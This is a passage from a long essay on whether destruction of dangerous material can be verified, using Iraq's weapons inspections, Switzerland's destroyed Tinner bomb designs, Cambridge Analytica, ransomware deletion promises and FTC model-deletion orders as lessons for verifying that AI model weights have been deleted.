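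By then the inspectors could not reconstruct what had happened. They dug up fragments of bombs and warheads where Iraq said it had destroyed them, which showed some weapons had ended up there but not how many had existed. Biological agent that soldiers had poured into the ground was even harder to measure. The size of the original stock was uncertain too, because Iraq had used large numbers of chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s.

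Hans Blix, who led the inspectors by then, gave the Security Council an example in January 2003. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs in the war with Iran, but an Iraqi air force document put the figure at 13,000. The missing 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, and Blix said the inspectors had to treat them as unaccounted for. The discrepancy could have come from either a clerical error or a hidden arsenal.

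The Action Team had better evidence, largely because it had seized papers that Iraq never meant to show it. In September 1991 it raided two office buildings and refused to give up what it found in the second, which led to a stand-off in a car park that lasted several days. The team used two progress reports on the bomb programme from these raids to guide its work for years. Inspectors looking for centrifuges also had the serial numbers of machines that foreign companies had delivered to Iraq, and searched for those machines.

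The team made its own mistakes. It feared that its mandate would soon end, so it blew up buildings and destroyed centrifuge parts before examining them fully. When it later asked about them, the Iraqis often replied that it ought to know what it had destroyed. Even so, by 1997 the IAEA had what it called a "technically coherent picture" of the nuclear programme, with some gaps that it did not consider important. The inspectors responsible for chemical and biological weapons never put together a comparable picture of those programmes.

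### A gap read as concealment

The outside world had good reason to distrust Iraq. Kelley writes that from 1991 to about 1995 Iraq refused to give complete and truthful answers to most technical questions. Its denials in 2002 were essentially true, but they resembled the earlier ones.

Kelley says that Iraqi officials worked hard to help the inspectors who returned in late 2002, because cooperation was their only hope of avoiding war. He says Washington kept pressing the Action Team to declare publicly that there were "unsettled issues", and chose minor ones that nobody was likely to resolve. Kelley is defending his own colleagues, but later findings support their work. He also rejects the common theory that Saddam Hussein left doubt about his weapons to deter an attack. He says Iraq stated clearly, at least about its nuclear programme, that all activity had stopped after 1991.

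After the invasion the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group, with more than a thousand staff, to find the weapons. The group could question prisoners, read captured files and go almost anywhere. Its final report, in 2004, confirmed nearly all the Action Team's findings on the absence of a nuclear programme. It also concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, apart from some old, abandoned munitions. Iraq appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, but the group lacked the evidence to show that it had destroyed them all.

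So Iraq had failed to prove its claim, and even an occupying power could not fully confirm it. Iraq was not an honest state, and the Survey Group thought Saddam hoped to rebuild some of his weapons once sanctions ended. But a government that had always told the truth would have had much the same difficulty if it had burned the records and blown up the stock without witnesses. Even a very thorough search can miss small leftovers. In 2012 the IAEA concluded that Iraq had no undeclared nuclear material, but two years later some kilograms of undeclared uranium compounds turned up in Mosul.

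### How much a clean inspection proves

A short calculation shows how far an inspection that finds nothing should change an observer's mind. Let *h* be the probability, before the inspection, that the holder has a hidden stock, and *d* the probability that the inspection would find such a stock if it existed. An inspection can come up clean in two ways:

- The holder has nothing hidden, which has probability 1 − *h*.
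- The holder has a hidden stock and the inspectors miss it, which has probability *h*(1 − *d*).

These add up to 1 − *hd*. The probability that a stock exists despite the clean result is the second divided by the total:

*h*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *hd*)

Suppose an observer puts the chance of a hidden stock at 30 per cent. If an inspection would find the stock nine times out of ten, as might be the case for a large plant or tonnes of material, a clean result reduces the chance to 0.03/0.73, or about 4 per cent. A search for a single drive, which could be in any desk, bank vault or foreign data centre, might succeed one time in twenty. A clean result then reduces the chance only from 30 per cent to 0.285/0.985, or about 29 per cent.

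Matching the single strong inspection would take about 45 of these weak searches, even if each had an independent chance of success. In practice the chances are not independent, because every search will miss a drive hidden where nobody thinks to look.

The observer's initial suspicion also matters. For a state that has lied for years, *h* might be 70 per cent, and the strong inspection would still leave a 19 per cent chance of a hidden stock. For a holder with a good record and no obvious reason to cheat, *h* might be 5 per cent, and a nearly useless search would leave it at about 5 per cent. These figures are invented, but they help explain why South Africa could satisfy governments with an incomplete account while Iraq could not.

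Forden and his colleagues at Sandia have developed a similar but more elaborate method. Inspectors look for gaps and inconsistencies in a country's account and use Bayesian statistics, of which the formula above is a simple case, to estimate how much each one matters. The results still depend on somebody's judgement of the probabilities, but inspectors must record their reasons so others can challenge them.

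### Could people reveal a hidden file?

One objection is that inspectors do not rely on searching buildings. Intelligence services intercept messages, employees talk and suppliers keep invoices, all of which can raise *d*. A person who knows about a secret copy can reveal it however small it is.

Iraq provides some support for this. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the nuclear weapons programme, defected to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq then blamed him for the earlier obstruction and released a large batch of withheld documents, so his defection revealed far more than his testimony alone.

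The chance of a leak depends on how many people know the secret. Suppose that each of them has a 5 per cent chance of revealing it over the life of an agreement, independently of the others. If 20 people know, the chance that at least one talks is 64 per cent, and a 30 per cent suspicion that something was hidden should fall to about 13 per cent if nobody does. If only two know, the chance that at least one talks is just under 10 per cent, and the same suspicion should fall only to about 28 per cent if nobody does. A bomb programme needs a large staff for years, but one administrator can copy a model in an evening.

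Human sources also make false accusations. Informants told the Action Team in 1992 that Iraq had buried highly enriched uranium in graveyards, which contradicted the technical evidence that Iraq had never learned to produce it. Others claimed that Saddam had weapons factories under his palaces. The inspectors found nothing when they visited the palaces in 1998, and neither did the thousands of foreign troops who lived in them after 2003. Kelley recalls that such stories kept reaching the press, where critics used them to argue that the inspectors were timid and that sanctions should continue.

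Even true testimony may not prove that nothing was kept. Kamel, a defector, told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. He was largely correct, but his word could not replace the missing records.

The objection is strongest when the holder wants to use what it has hidden. Running a large model takes hardware, electricity and staff, all of which an informant or an intelligence service could notice. A copy that sits unused on a drive gives them almost nothing to find, so *d* may be fairly high for a forbidden model run in secret but close to zero for a spare copy kept for later.

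### Records from before the agreement

A statement made after the event is weak evidence because an honest holder and a cheat would both make it. South Africa's electricity figures were more convincing because staff had recorded them for ordinary business reasons, years before anyone planned to show them to an inspector. If South Africa's declaration had been false, the figures would probably not have matched it.

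The nearest equivalent for a model would be a continuous record of who had access to the weights, when they copied them and where each copy went. A developer cannot convincingly create one after agreeing to delete the model. Nuclear inspectors' routine methods offer only limited help. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares the itemised list of nuclear material that each facility must submit with a possible list of the hardware in a data centre. She considers the idea hardly feasible for now because no international body has the power to demand such lists. They could help establish which models a developer had trained, a use anticipated in some draft treaties, but they would not show how many copies exist.

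Monitoring that is already running when weights are copied has a better chance of detecting the copy. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. Their paper, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, recommends continuous monitoring of computing as the main safeguard for an AI treaty, with site visits as a backstop. Their proposal draws on sources such as power use and chip exports, but a monitor on the servers that hold the weights could also detect a file being copied. An inspector who arrived a year later would have to find the drive holding the copy.

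Such records would also avoid a conflict South Africa faced between preserving evidence and destroying dangerous documents. Kelley's first lesson from his inspections is that nobody should destroy evidence before experts have analysed it thoroughly. But in 1993 the IAEA team itself recommended that South Africa destroy its remaining weapons archive after three months. A log of copies does not contain the weights, so a developer can delete the model and keep the log. An outside party would need to receive each entry as it is made, since a developer that holds the only log can delete the entry for the extra copy.

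## Switzerland: digital bomb designs destroyed, then found again

In February 2008, under IAEA supervision, Switzerland burned nuclear weapon designs it had seized from smugglers. Ten months later a prosecutor found copies in his own office's archive. The smugglers had kept the designs on computers, where they were as easy to copy as model weights. The government seems not to have wanted to keep any copies.

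### The Tinners' computers

Friedrich Tinner, an engineer from the Rhine valley in eastern Switzerland, began dealing with A. Q. Khan in the mid-1970s and supplied centrifuge parts for Pakistan's bomb programme. His sons Urs and Marco later joined the business, and the family kept supplying Khan when he sold nuclear technology to other countries, including Libya. Marcel Gyr, who interviewed several people involved, tells the story in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* (2019).

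In February 2004 the IAEA told Swiss diplomats that it suspected Friedrich and Urs of working for Khan's network. Three days later the Malaysian police accused all three men of helping Libya's enrichment programme, according to DélCdG's *Affaire Tinner* (2009), the French edition of a Swiss parliamentary inquiry's report. Swiss investigators seized the family's papers and computers that year. The former weapons inspector David Albright writes in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (2008) that the computer files came to more than 1,000 megabytes. That is about a thousandth of the size of an AI model with one trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each.

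The files were encrypted and hard to read. Switzerland had no nuclear weapons experts, so in 2006 it asked the IAEA for help, and the agency's specialists identified weapon designs in the files. Libya had bought plans for a bulky Chinese warhead tested in 1966. The Tinners had plans for a smaller, more advanced one, which Albright thought would fit Iranian and North Korean missiles. An IAEA expert who later examined some of the pages said they did not contain everything needed to build a weapon. A buyer would also have needed enriched uranium and a workshop.

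### Hand over or destroy

The IAEA advised the Swiss to contact the United States or the other recognised nuclear powers. According to Albright, Washington began asking for the files in spring 2006. Christoph Blocher, the Swiss justice minister, learned of the designs that July from the American attorney general, Alberto Gonzales. In Gyr's account, Gonzales wanted Switzerland to hand over all the investigation files and drop the case against the Tinners, who had been informants for the CIA.

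Blocher proposed instead to destroy the material in Switzerland under the IAEA's supervision. This would remove the danger and probably end the prosecution for lack of evidence, as the Americans wished. In July 2007 he flew to Washington and settled the plan with Mike McConnell, the US director of national intelligence, subject to the Swiss cabinet's approval. Blocher later said in a television documentary that he had refused an American request for the files, according to an Associated Press story in Dawn. When the cabinet faced the same choice again in 2009, it cited both security and sovereignty as reasons for destroying the designs itself.

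GPDel's *Fall Tinner* (2009), the German edition of the parliamentary inquiry, reports that the United States had suggested a third option, which was to place the designs in the custody of a nuclear-weapon state and give Swiss prosecutors continued access. The cabinet never considered it. This would have preserved the evidence and done little to spread knowledge of how to build a bomb, since the custodian would already have had nuclear weapons.

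The Americans may have obtained the files anyway. Albright thought they had probably received at least part of them in autumn 2007, though he admitted that the public information was unclear. They may also have already had a copy for years. According to a book by Catherine Collins and Douglas Frantz, summarised by Gyr, a CIA team broke into Marco Tinner's house in June 2003 while colleagues met him at a hotel in Liechtenstein. In two hours the team copied everything on his computers, including the weapon plans. Albright, however, believed that the Tinners had not told the CIA about the designs. Both accounts could be true if the CIA had copied encrypted files and not read them all.

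Switzerland consented under some diplomatic pressure, though not under threat of force. Swiss prosecutors wanted to charge the CIA officers over the break-in and needed the cabinet's permission to do so. In August 2007 Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, telephoned the Swiss foreign minister, Micheline Calmy-Rey. Rice complained that Switzerland had known about the smuggling for years and done nothing, and warned that a public trial would damage relations. A Swiss memorandum from 1979 does record an American request to stop such exports to Pakistan, which Switzerland did not heed. Calmy-Rey says she remembers the call only faintly and gave more weight to her own ministry's report. Three weeks after the call, the cabinet refused permission to prosecute.

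### Three days at the incinerator

On 14 November 2007 the cabinet used its constitutional emergency powers to order the destruction of everything investigators had seized from the Tinners, including all copies. The order covered ordinary business papers as well as weapon designs, because nobody had separated the dangerous pages in time. The director of the Federal Office of Justice led the work, and his team collected files from various federal offices until the end of December.

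For three days in late February 2008, vans escorted by unmarked police cars drove to a waste incinerator on the edge of Bern. They carried 1.9 tonnes of material, including shredded paper, smashed hard drives, valves and tubes. Senior police officials did much of the shredding themselves so that few people would know the secret. They had not realised that shredded paper takes up about three times its original space, and their storeroom nearly overflowed. The Neue Zürcher Zeitung reports that the CIA's station chief in Geneva watched the operation.

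President Pascal Couchepin announced the destruction on 23 May 2008. He said the government had wanted to stop terrorists from getting the designs, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow Switzerland to keep them. *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* quotes a diplomat familiar with the case who was unconvinced and said that if the Swiss could protect billions in numbered bank accounts, "they can guard a few CDs."

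Five current and former Bush administration officials gave another explanation in a New York Times article, which MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reprinted as *At U.S. Prodding, Switzerland Destroyed Kahn Network Data*. They said Washington had urged destruction mainly to hide the Tinners' work for the CIA, which had paid the family up to $10 million. The security argument was probably sincere too, but it does not explain the timing. The parliamentary inquiry found that the cabinet first examined the risk from the designs 16 months after the justice ministry learned of them, when there was no specific threat. The inquiry judged the destruction of all the evidence disproportionate.

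### The set in the archive

On 16 December 2008 the prosecutor in charge of the Tinner case came across 39 binders in the archive of the Federal Prosecutor's Office. They contained copies of seized documents, including the weapon designs. The justice minister learned of the find at once, but the parliamentary delegation investigating the destruction did not hear of it until 28 January, nine days after finishing its report.

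The delegation reopened its inquiry and traced the binders to a routine offer of an extra copy, according to GPK und GPDel's *Jahresbericht 2009 der Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen und der Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation der eidgenössischen Räte* (2010), an annual report on parliament's oversight work. In spring 2006 the federal police were about to send the prosecutors their final report on the Tinners. They made a copy for themselves and asked whether the prosecutors wanted one too. Administrative staff said yes, to save copying later, and did not tell the prosecutor in charge. There was no room for the binders elsewhere, so they went into the archive, where everyone forgot them.

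All this happened before Blocher first spoke with Gonzales, when nobody had reason to treat the papers as anything other than a case file. Gyr writes that the mystery of the copies was never entirely solved, but the delegation's explanation is detailed and plausible, and it does not depend on anyone having hidden them.

The search had missed other copies too. Some had reached the Federal Criminal Court and the Federal Supreme Court with the Tinners' appeals. In April 2009 the Criminal Court wrote to ask the justice ministry what precautions to take with its set. The ministry did not reply, and later said it had never received the letter.

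A cooperative government, working with international observers, did not know about all the copies in its own offices. The IAEA could vouch only for what Swiss officials had brought to it. The delegation thought a careful study of how the offices handled their files would have revealed the archive set. It held the project's leader responsible for not checking systematically who had made, passed on, copied and stored documents.

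Secrecy may have made that check harder. The delegation had already found that the project team did not know every aspect of the case and that the secrecy rules disrupted the team's work. The people most likely to remember an extra copy of a file are often clerks and technicians, and those running a secret operation have reason to exclude them. A developer deleting a model in secret would likewise have reason to exclude the engineer who set up a backup two years earlier.

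### Too dangerous to keep, too useful to burn

The binders were also evidence in an ongoing criminal case. The government had expected the prosecution to collapse, but an investigating magistrate, Andreas Müller, had taken it up in March 2008. He learned of the surviving copies only when the public did, on 1 April 2009, because the head of the Federal Office of Justice had forbidden the prosecutors to tell him. Five weeks later he received 24 of the 39 binders.

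The cabinet hoped that the IAEA would take the most sensitive papers and keep them available to the court, but the agency declined. In June it advised that a state without nuclear weapons should not, in principle, possess weapon documents, though its purpose in holding them mattered. Switzerland could keep them for a prosecution if it strictly limited access, and destroying them would be safest once the case was over. The treaty did not forbid Switzerland to hold the papers on uranium enrichment.

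On 24 June the cabinet decided to remove 103 pages of weapon designs and destroy them without waiting for the trial. It would replace them with filler pages describing what each original had contained. The court and the defence could read the enrichment papers and take notes by hand, but could not copy them. In July an IAEA expert confirmed that the filler pages described the originals correctly.

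The Federal Criminal Court objected that descriptions might not be enough for a fair trial, a reasonable concern because a defendant who disputes what a drawing shows needs the drawing. The parliamentary delegation added that a sovereign state should be able to store fewer than a hundred pages safely. The binders had spent two and a half years behind an alarmed door without apparent harm. But the people guarding them had forgotten they were there, which gives some support to the cabinet's view that dangerous papers should not be left in archives.

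With the court's backing, Müller arrived at the federal police headquarters on 9 July with a search warrant and seven armed officers from the canton of Bern. Armed federal police blocked their way. They argued over a safe that held the key to the storeroom, and the most senior federal policeman present sat on the safe. After hours of negotiation, the two sides agreed to seal it and take it to a bank, and Müller left without the files.

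The cabinet then postponed the burning, and Müller eventually saw most of the documents under tight restrictions. He never saw binder number 10, which dealt with the Tinners' work for the CIA. That binder was not among the weapon designs, yet the government insisted on withholding it, which supports the American officials' account that protecting the CIA was at least one of the motives.

The prosecutors eventually settled for a plea bargain, which the Federal Criminal Court approved on 25 September 2012. Ackermann, Bühlmann and Hirter (2025), in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*, explain that the court agreed because the loss of key evidence would probably have led to dropped charges or acquittals in a full trial. Friedrich received a two-year suspended sentence. Urs received 50 months and Marco 41, but neither returned to prison because both had already spent long enough in detention.

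The government burned the surviving copies in mid-March 2013, once the judgments were final. It announced this on 26 March, according to the Swiss Parliament's official chronology, *Fall Tinner*. Not counting duplicates, the weapon designs came to 58 pages. Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* reports that IAEA representatives supervised the burning and that the agency took away a few enrichment papers at its own request.

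Courts could face a similar conflict over a dangerous AI model. Its weights might be the best evidence of what a developer had built, and a defendant might want to test the model to challenge the prosecution's claims. A written record of earlier tests could replace the weights in the case file, but nobody could use it to run new tests. The IAEA's advice offers a reasonable compromise of keeping one closely guarded copy for a stated purpose and destroying it when that purpose ends.

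### Copies beyond Switzerland's reach

Even a perfect search of Swiss offices would have missed copies the network had made before 2004. Albright doubted that the Tinners had stored the designs only on the computers the police seized, and a senior IAEA official told him that others were bound to have received them. In 2008 the brothers refused to tell the Swiss authorities where the designs were. According to press reports, prosecutors opposed Marco's release from detention because he might still have sensitive information about building bombs.

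Albright inferred that other copies existed from how the network did business, but there was also some direct evidence. Crail notes that investigators reportedly found the same design on computers linked to the network in Bangkok and several other cities. Nobody has publicly established that Iran or North Korea obtained it. The IAEA worried that some of the network's electronic documents were still in circulation.

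Khan denied having sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya or North Korea and blamed Western suppliers. He said his 2004 confession had been coerced and that the documents Switzerland destroyed would have done much to clear him. Pakistan's foreign ministry insisted that no foreigner had access to its weapon designs, although Albright reports that Pakistani officials were privately shocked when the IAEA told them of the find. Khan had an obvious interest in denying the sales, and Pakistan would not let the IAEA question him. But Switzerland had burned most of the Tinners' records, which also made it harder to find out who else had received the designs.

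## Cambridge Analytica and data extortion: promises to delete

Swiss officials wanted to destroy every copy of the bomb designs and still missed some. A holder that wants to keep a copy can do so much more easily if the party it promises cannot search its computers and must take its word. Facebook was in that position when it asked Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to delete data on tens of millions of people, and so is anyone who pays a criminal to erase stolen files. Investigators later seized computers from Cambridge Analytica and a large extortion gang, so the promises can be compared with what the holders had done.

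### How Facebook got its certificates

In 2014 a company run by Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, paid about 270,000 Facebook users to take a personality test through an app. The app also collected data on their friends, and Facebook estimated that it gathered data on up to 87 million people in all. Kogan predicted the personalities of about 30 million Americans. Although Facebook's rules forbade such sales, he sold the results to Cambridge Analytica, which wanted them for political advertising.

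Facebook learned of the arrangement from a Guardian story published on 11 December 2015. The American financial regulator, the SEC (2019), described what followed in a complaint against Facebook. A Facebook employee contacted Kogan and Cambridge Analytica that day, and within days both confirmed that Kogan had handed over personality scores. The employee told them to delete the scores and told Kogan to delete everything his app had collected. Cambridge Analytica later replied that it had deleted what it received.

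Formal certificates took much longer. Kogan signed one in June 2016, as part of a settlement with Facebook. He stated that he had deleted all his data, but also admitted giving Cambridge Analytica users' names, birthdays, locations and some of their page likes, which contradicted what both had said in December. Facebook then had good reason to think that Cambridge Analytica had misdescribed what it held, but it waited another ten months for the company's own certificate and accepted it without an inspection. Alexander Nix, a director of the parent group, SCL, signed that certificate on about 3 April 2017. In a letter to Parliament, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office or ICO (2020), quoted his declaration that the data had been "accounted for and permanently deleted and destroyed from both active and redundant storage".

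Facebook seems to have verified deletion only by collecting signatures. Christopher Wylie, who had worked with Cambridge Analytica and also received some of the data, got a letter from Facebook's lawyers in August 2016. According to Fudzilla's *Trump and Brexit campaigners exploited Facebook hack*, he said they asked him only to tick a box on a form and post it back, and that nobody examined his computers. Wylie was accusing both companies, so he had reason to make the check sound weak, but Facebook's own statements fit his account. In *Questions for the Record* (2018), its written answers to a Senate committee, Facebook said it still hoped to carry out a forensic audit of Cambridge Analytica's systems, almost three years after it first demanded deletion. By then the ICO held the only known copy of those systems.

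Facebook had ample reason to be suspicious. According to the SEC, Facebook employees who worked on political advertising had called Cambridge Analytica "sketchy (to say the least)". In the second half of 2016, some of them also knew that the firm was naming its advertising audiences after personality traits.

But Facebook had reasons not to look too hard. If it had found that the certificates were false, it would have had embarrassing news for its users and investors, whom it had not told about the original sale. The recipient of a deletion promise may prefer a signed statement to an inspection if it wants the problem to be over. In March 2017, shortly before Nix signed, Facebook's press office told reporters that the company's investigation had found nothing to suggest wrongdoing.

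### What the seized computers showed

Wylie took his story to The Observer, which reported in March 2018 that New York Times journalists had seen some of the raw data. Facebook suspended Cambridge Analytica, Kogan and Wylie on 16 March. In *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook*, Grewal (2018), one of Facebook's senior lawyers, confirmed that all three had certified they destroyed the data.

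The ICO asked to enter Cambridge Analytica's offices on 7 March. The company missed the deadline and offered terms that the regulator found unacceptable. The High Court granted a warrant on 23 March, and officers searched from eight that evening until three in the morning. The ICO's *Investigation into data analytics for political purposes update* notes that some of the seized servers had been disconnected, so an inspection on the company's terms would have missed them. Some servers were also physically damaged. Investigators went through 42 computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data, enough space for 350 copies of a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits.

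They found that Cambridge Analytica had made some effort to keep its promise. Staff ran keyword searches in early 2016 to find and delete Kogan's data. Around the time Nix signed the certificate, they ran scripts that removed more of it from linked databases and backups, including a database named "kogan_import" and files on Amazon's cloud service. So the company's earlier assurance had been wrong for more than a year. Its employees were also confused about how well the deletion had worked.

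Cambridge Analytica had matched Kogan's records to its own voter files by name, date of birth and location, then used the combined data to calculate new scores. A keyword search for Kogan's name would find the original import but could easily miss a column of scores derived from it. According to the ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018), employees confirmed that some models built from the Facebook data may have survived, although the deletion certificates were supposed to cover anything derived from it. The US Federal Trade Commission later ordered the company to delete its algorithms as well.

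Other copies were outside the company's control. The ICO found data in personal Gmail accounts and on various servers, and evidence that Kogan had shared it with Wylie's company and with researchers in Cambridge and Toronto. Nix could not have known what was on those machines, and he may not have known what was on his own company's, because the ICO described its computer systems as chaotic and found passwords on Post-it notes on the office walls. It isn't clear whether he lied, but he could not have known that his certificate was true.

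The false assurance cost Cambridge Analytica very little in fines. It went into administration, a form of insolvency, in May 2018, and the ICO decided that a large fine would only hurt its creditors. A prosecution led to an £18,000 fine, but for ignoring an order to answer one man's request for his own data. Nix lost the right to serve as a company director for seven years over various conduct issues at the group. The ICO fined Facebook £500,000, the legal maximum, for failing to protect its users' information.

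The ICO destroyed some of the material it had seized, but it required the other people and organisations it had contacted to certify that they had deleted theirs. Although a search warrant had let it examine one company's computers, it had no practical way to do the same for everyone who might have received a copy.

### Paying criminals to delete

Ransomware gangs break into an organisation's computers, encrypt the files and demand money for the key. Many also copy the files first and threaten to publish them. A victim who pays is then paying for both the key and a promise to delete the stolen copy. The victim can find out within hours whether the key works, but has no way to test whether the gang has kept its promise.

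LockBit was one of the largest of these gangs for several years. It emerged in 2019, attacked more than 2,000 victims and took over $120 million in ransoms, according to Holyrood's *UK leads international crackdown of major cybercriminal group*. Its organisers supplied the software and a website for leaked files, and partners called affiliates carried out the attacks and shared the proceeds.

In February 2024 British police, working with the FBI and other forces, took over LockBit's systems. The National Crime Agency announced in *International investigation disrupts the world's most harmful cyber crime group* (2024) that some of the data there belonged to victims who had paid. After further analysis, the agency reported that LockBit did not routinely delete stolen data after payment. The files were on LockBit's own servers or on file-sharing sites such as Mega, according to *LockBit Locked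 down*, a summary by the law firm DAC Beachcroft. Police had a motive to publicise the find because they want to discourage ransom payments, but they could also examine the servers directly.

Even LockBit's affiliates did not know that the group was keeping the data, according to *Did LockBit really delete your data if you paid them* (2024). An affiliate who promised deletion may therefore have been sincere.

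PowerSchool, whose student information system is the most commonly used in American schools, made a similar payment. In December 2024, thieves broke into its customer support portal and took records on about 62 million students and 9 million teachers, according to TechRadar's *PowerSchool hackers return, and may not have deleted stolen data as promised*. Information Security Buzz reported that PowerSchool paid an undisclosed ransom and received a video of the data's deletion. In January 2025 the company would not confirm that it had paid, but said it believed the data had been deleted and not copied further, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PowerSchool Admits Ransom Payment Amid Fresh Extortion Demands*. It also told customers that it had observed the deletion (Dissent, 2025, *PowerSchool paid a hacker’s extortion demand*).

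That May, somebody used data from the same theft to demand money from the schools themselves. A source told The Record, a cybersecurity news service, that four school boards had received demands. Staff in more than 20 North Carolina districts got emails asking for Bitcoin, according to Whiteboard Advisors' *More K12 districts are facing hacker ransom demands*. PowerSchool referred only to "a threat actor", which left open whether the original thief had kept a copy or somebody else had obtained one.

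The video was almost worthless as evidence, because a thief with a second copy could have made the same video. PowerSchool, like Facebook, had a commercial reason to accept weak evidence, since its customers wanted reassurance. The students and teachers whose records were stolen had no say in whether to accept it.

It is hard to tell how often thieves keep copies of data they were paid to delete, because a copy that is never used will not show up in any survey. Infosecurity Magazine cites a 2024 Cybereason study which found that 78 per cent of victims who paid suffered a second ransomware attack, often by the same criminals. But that figure counts new attacks, not undeleted files, and Cybereason sells protection against such attacks.

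### When it pays to keep a promise

A secret copy of a file costs almost nothing to keep. If nobody can detect the copy, the holder can take the payment, sign a certificate of deletion and keep the file anyway, so the certificate gives the payer no assurance that anything was removed.

One reason to expect honesty is that a holder may want to be paid again. Suppose honest dealing would bring it a profit of *P* in each future period. Later profits are worth less to it than immediate ones, so it multiplies them by a discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, for each period it has to wait. Its future business is then worth

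*Pδ* + *Pδ*² + *Pδ*³ + … = *Pδ* / (1 − *δ*)

Suppose also that keeping a copy is worth *G* to the holder, that others discover the cheating with probability *q*, and that discovery ends all its future business. The holder keeps its word only if the expected loss is greater than the gain:

*q* · *P* · *δ* / (1 − *δ*) > *G*

With *P* = 1 and *δ* = 0.9, future business is worth 9, so if discovery were certain, the holder would cheat only if the copy were worth more than nine periods' profit. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the threshold for *G* falls to 0.9, or nine-tenths of one period's profit. If the chance is one in a hundred, the threshold is 0.09, or about a month's profit if each period is a year.

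The discount factor can also include the risk that the business will end. A gang that expects the police to close it down soon might have a *δ* of 0.5. Its future business would then be worth only 1, and at *q* = 0.1 it would cheat for anything above 0.1.

A holder can gain from breaking a promise to delete data even if it never uses the copy it keeps. Searching every backup and linked database is expensive, so a holder saves money by searching only some of them. This may explain Cambridge Analytica's incomplete deletion better than a plan to keep the data.

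LockBit had a lot of repeat business to protect and cared about its reputation. After one of its affiliates attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, its leader apologised, gave the hospital the decryption key for free and announced that the affiliate had been expelled. But the affiliate stayed in the programme and built 127 more attacks, according to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*. LockBit had protected its reputation by doing things outsiders could see, such as handing over a working key, but they could not see whether it had expelled the affiliate or deleted a victim's files.

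The formula probably also overstates how much a cheat loses when caught. PowerSchool paid the thieves even though British police had announced their findings about LockBit about ten months earlier. Victims in a crisis may pay even if there is only a small chance that the promise is genuine, and a gang with a ruined reputation can start again under a new name. If a holder that is caught loses only a third of its future business, the threshold in the first example falls from 0.9 to 0.3.

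### Applying the condition to a trained model

A company that gives up a model might have more to lose than a gang. It may depend on the recipient government for contracts, licences or access to chips, so its *P* could be large. A rival state, or a company about to close, may have no further business to protect.

The greater difficulty is that a hidden copy might never be discovered. PowerSchool's customers learned of the surviving copy because somebody threatened them with it. But a company that secretly used a forbidden model to write software or plan experiments would not have to reveal anything the model produced, and outsiders would see only a company doing good work. Light use on servers that already run other models would probably leave no trace outside the company.

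The holder can also put off the decision to cheat, which the formula treats as a single choice with a single risk. The holder can leave the copy unused while its relations with the recipient are good, and run it if those relations break down or a competitor pulls ahead. When the holder signs the certificate, *q* may be close to zero, so even a slight chance of needing the model later is enough reason to keep it.

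A legal penalty for a false certificate would help, but its deterrent effect is also multiplied by the chance of discovery, *q*. Suppose a copy is worth 5 to the holder and its future business is worth 9. If *q* is 0.1, the penalty has to exceed 41 to deter cheating. If *q* is 0.01, it has to exceed 491. Few companies could pay a fine many times the value of their business, and Cambridge Analytica's insolvency saved it from even an ordinary one. Making signatories personally liable would avoid the insolvency problem, but they would then need a way to check whether the certificate was true.

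Spreading the payment over many years, for as long as no copy comes to light, would give the holder some future income to protect. But the instalments have to grow tenfold each time *q* falls tenfold.

A bare promise is most reliable when the holder has no use for what it is giving up. Kazakhstan had no submarines that could use the uranium it gave up, and a developer may likewise have little use for a model that its newer ones have surpassed. But a recipient is likely to care most about the strongest models, which the holder would most like to keep.

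## US consent orders that made companies delete trained models

Since 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has ordered several companies to destroy trained models along with the data used to build them. These orders are the closest legal precedent for giving up a model by agreement. The FTC relies on signed assurances, as Facebook did when it asked Cambridge Analytica to delete its data, but the FTC takes them under oath and can seek penalties if a company breaks its word. None of the models was dangerous in the way that a bomb design is, and the FTC usually objected to how the companies had obtained or used the data.

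### How a company comes to sign

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, sets out the usual steps. The agency's consumer protection staff investigate a company, draft a complaint, and show it to the company with a proposed order. The company can then sign an agreement to avoid litigation. Everalbum signed without admitting or denying the allegations, and gave up its right to challenge the order in court. If the commissioners provisionally accept the agreement, they publish it for 30 days of public comment, after which they can make the order final or withdraw their acceptance.

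Everalbum could have refused to settle and defended itself, so its consent was real, though not entirely free. By settling, a company avoids a lawsuit and an official finding that it broke the law, and the FTC avoids having to prove its case.

The agreement provides for civil penalties for each violation but gives no figure. The FTC Act sets a maximum, which rises with inflation and was $53,088 in 2025. The Act also counts each day of a continuing failure to obey as a separate violation, so a company that kept a forbidden model for a year could owe up to about $19 million if the FTC found out. That would ruin many start-ups, but a developer with billions in revenue could easily pay it.

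A company accused of breaking an order may also pay no fine. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted an FTC order on information security in 2010, and in December 2023 the FTC accused it of violating that order. Rite Aid had filed for bankruptcy two months earlier. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) settled the case, imposed no fine and replaced the 2010 order with a new one.

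### Four orders compared

Besides Cambridge Analytica, the best-known cases involve Everalbum, WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and Rite Aid. Everalbum used its customers' photos to develop facial recognition, which it marketed to businesses, police forces and the military, as Sorenson recounts in a digest in Harvard's law and technology journal. WW and its subsidiary Kurbo ran a weight-management app for children as young as eight and, according to the FTC, collected their data without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. Rite Aid used facial recognition in its shops, allegedly without taking reasonable steps to prevent harm to customers.

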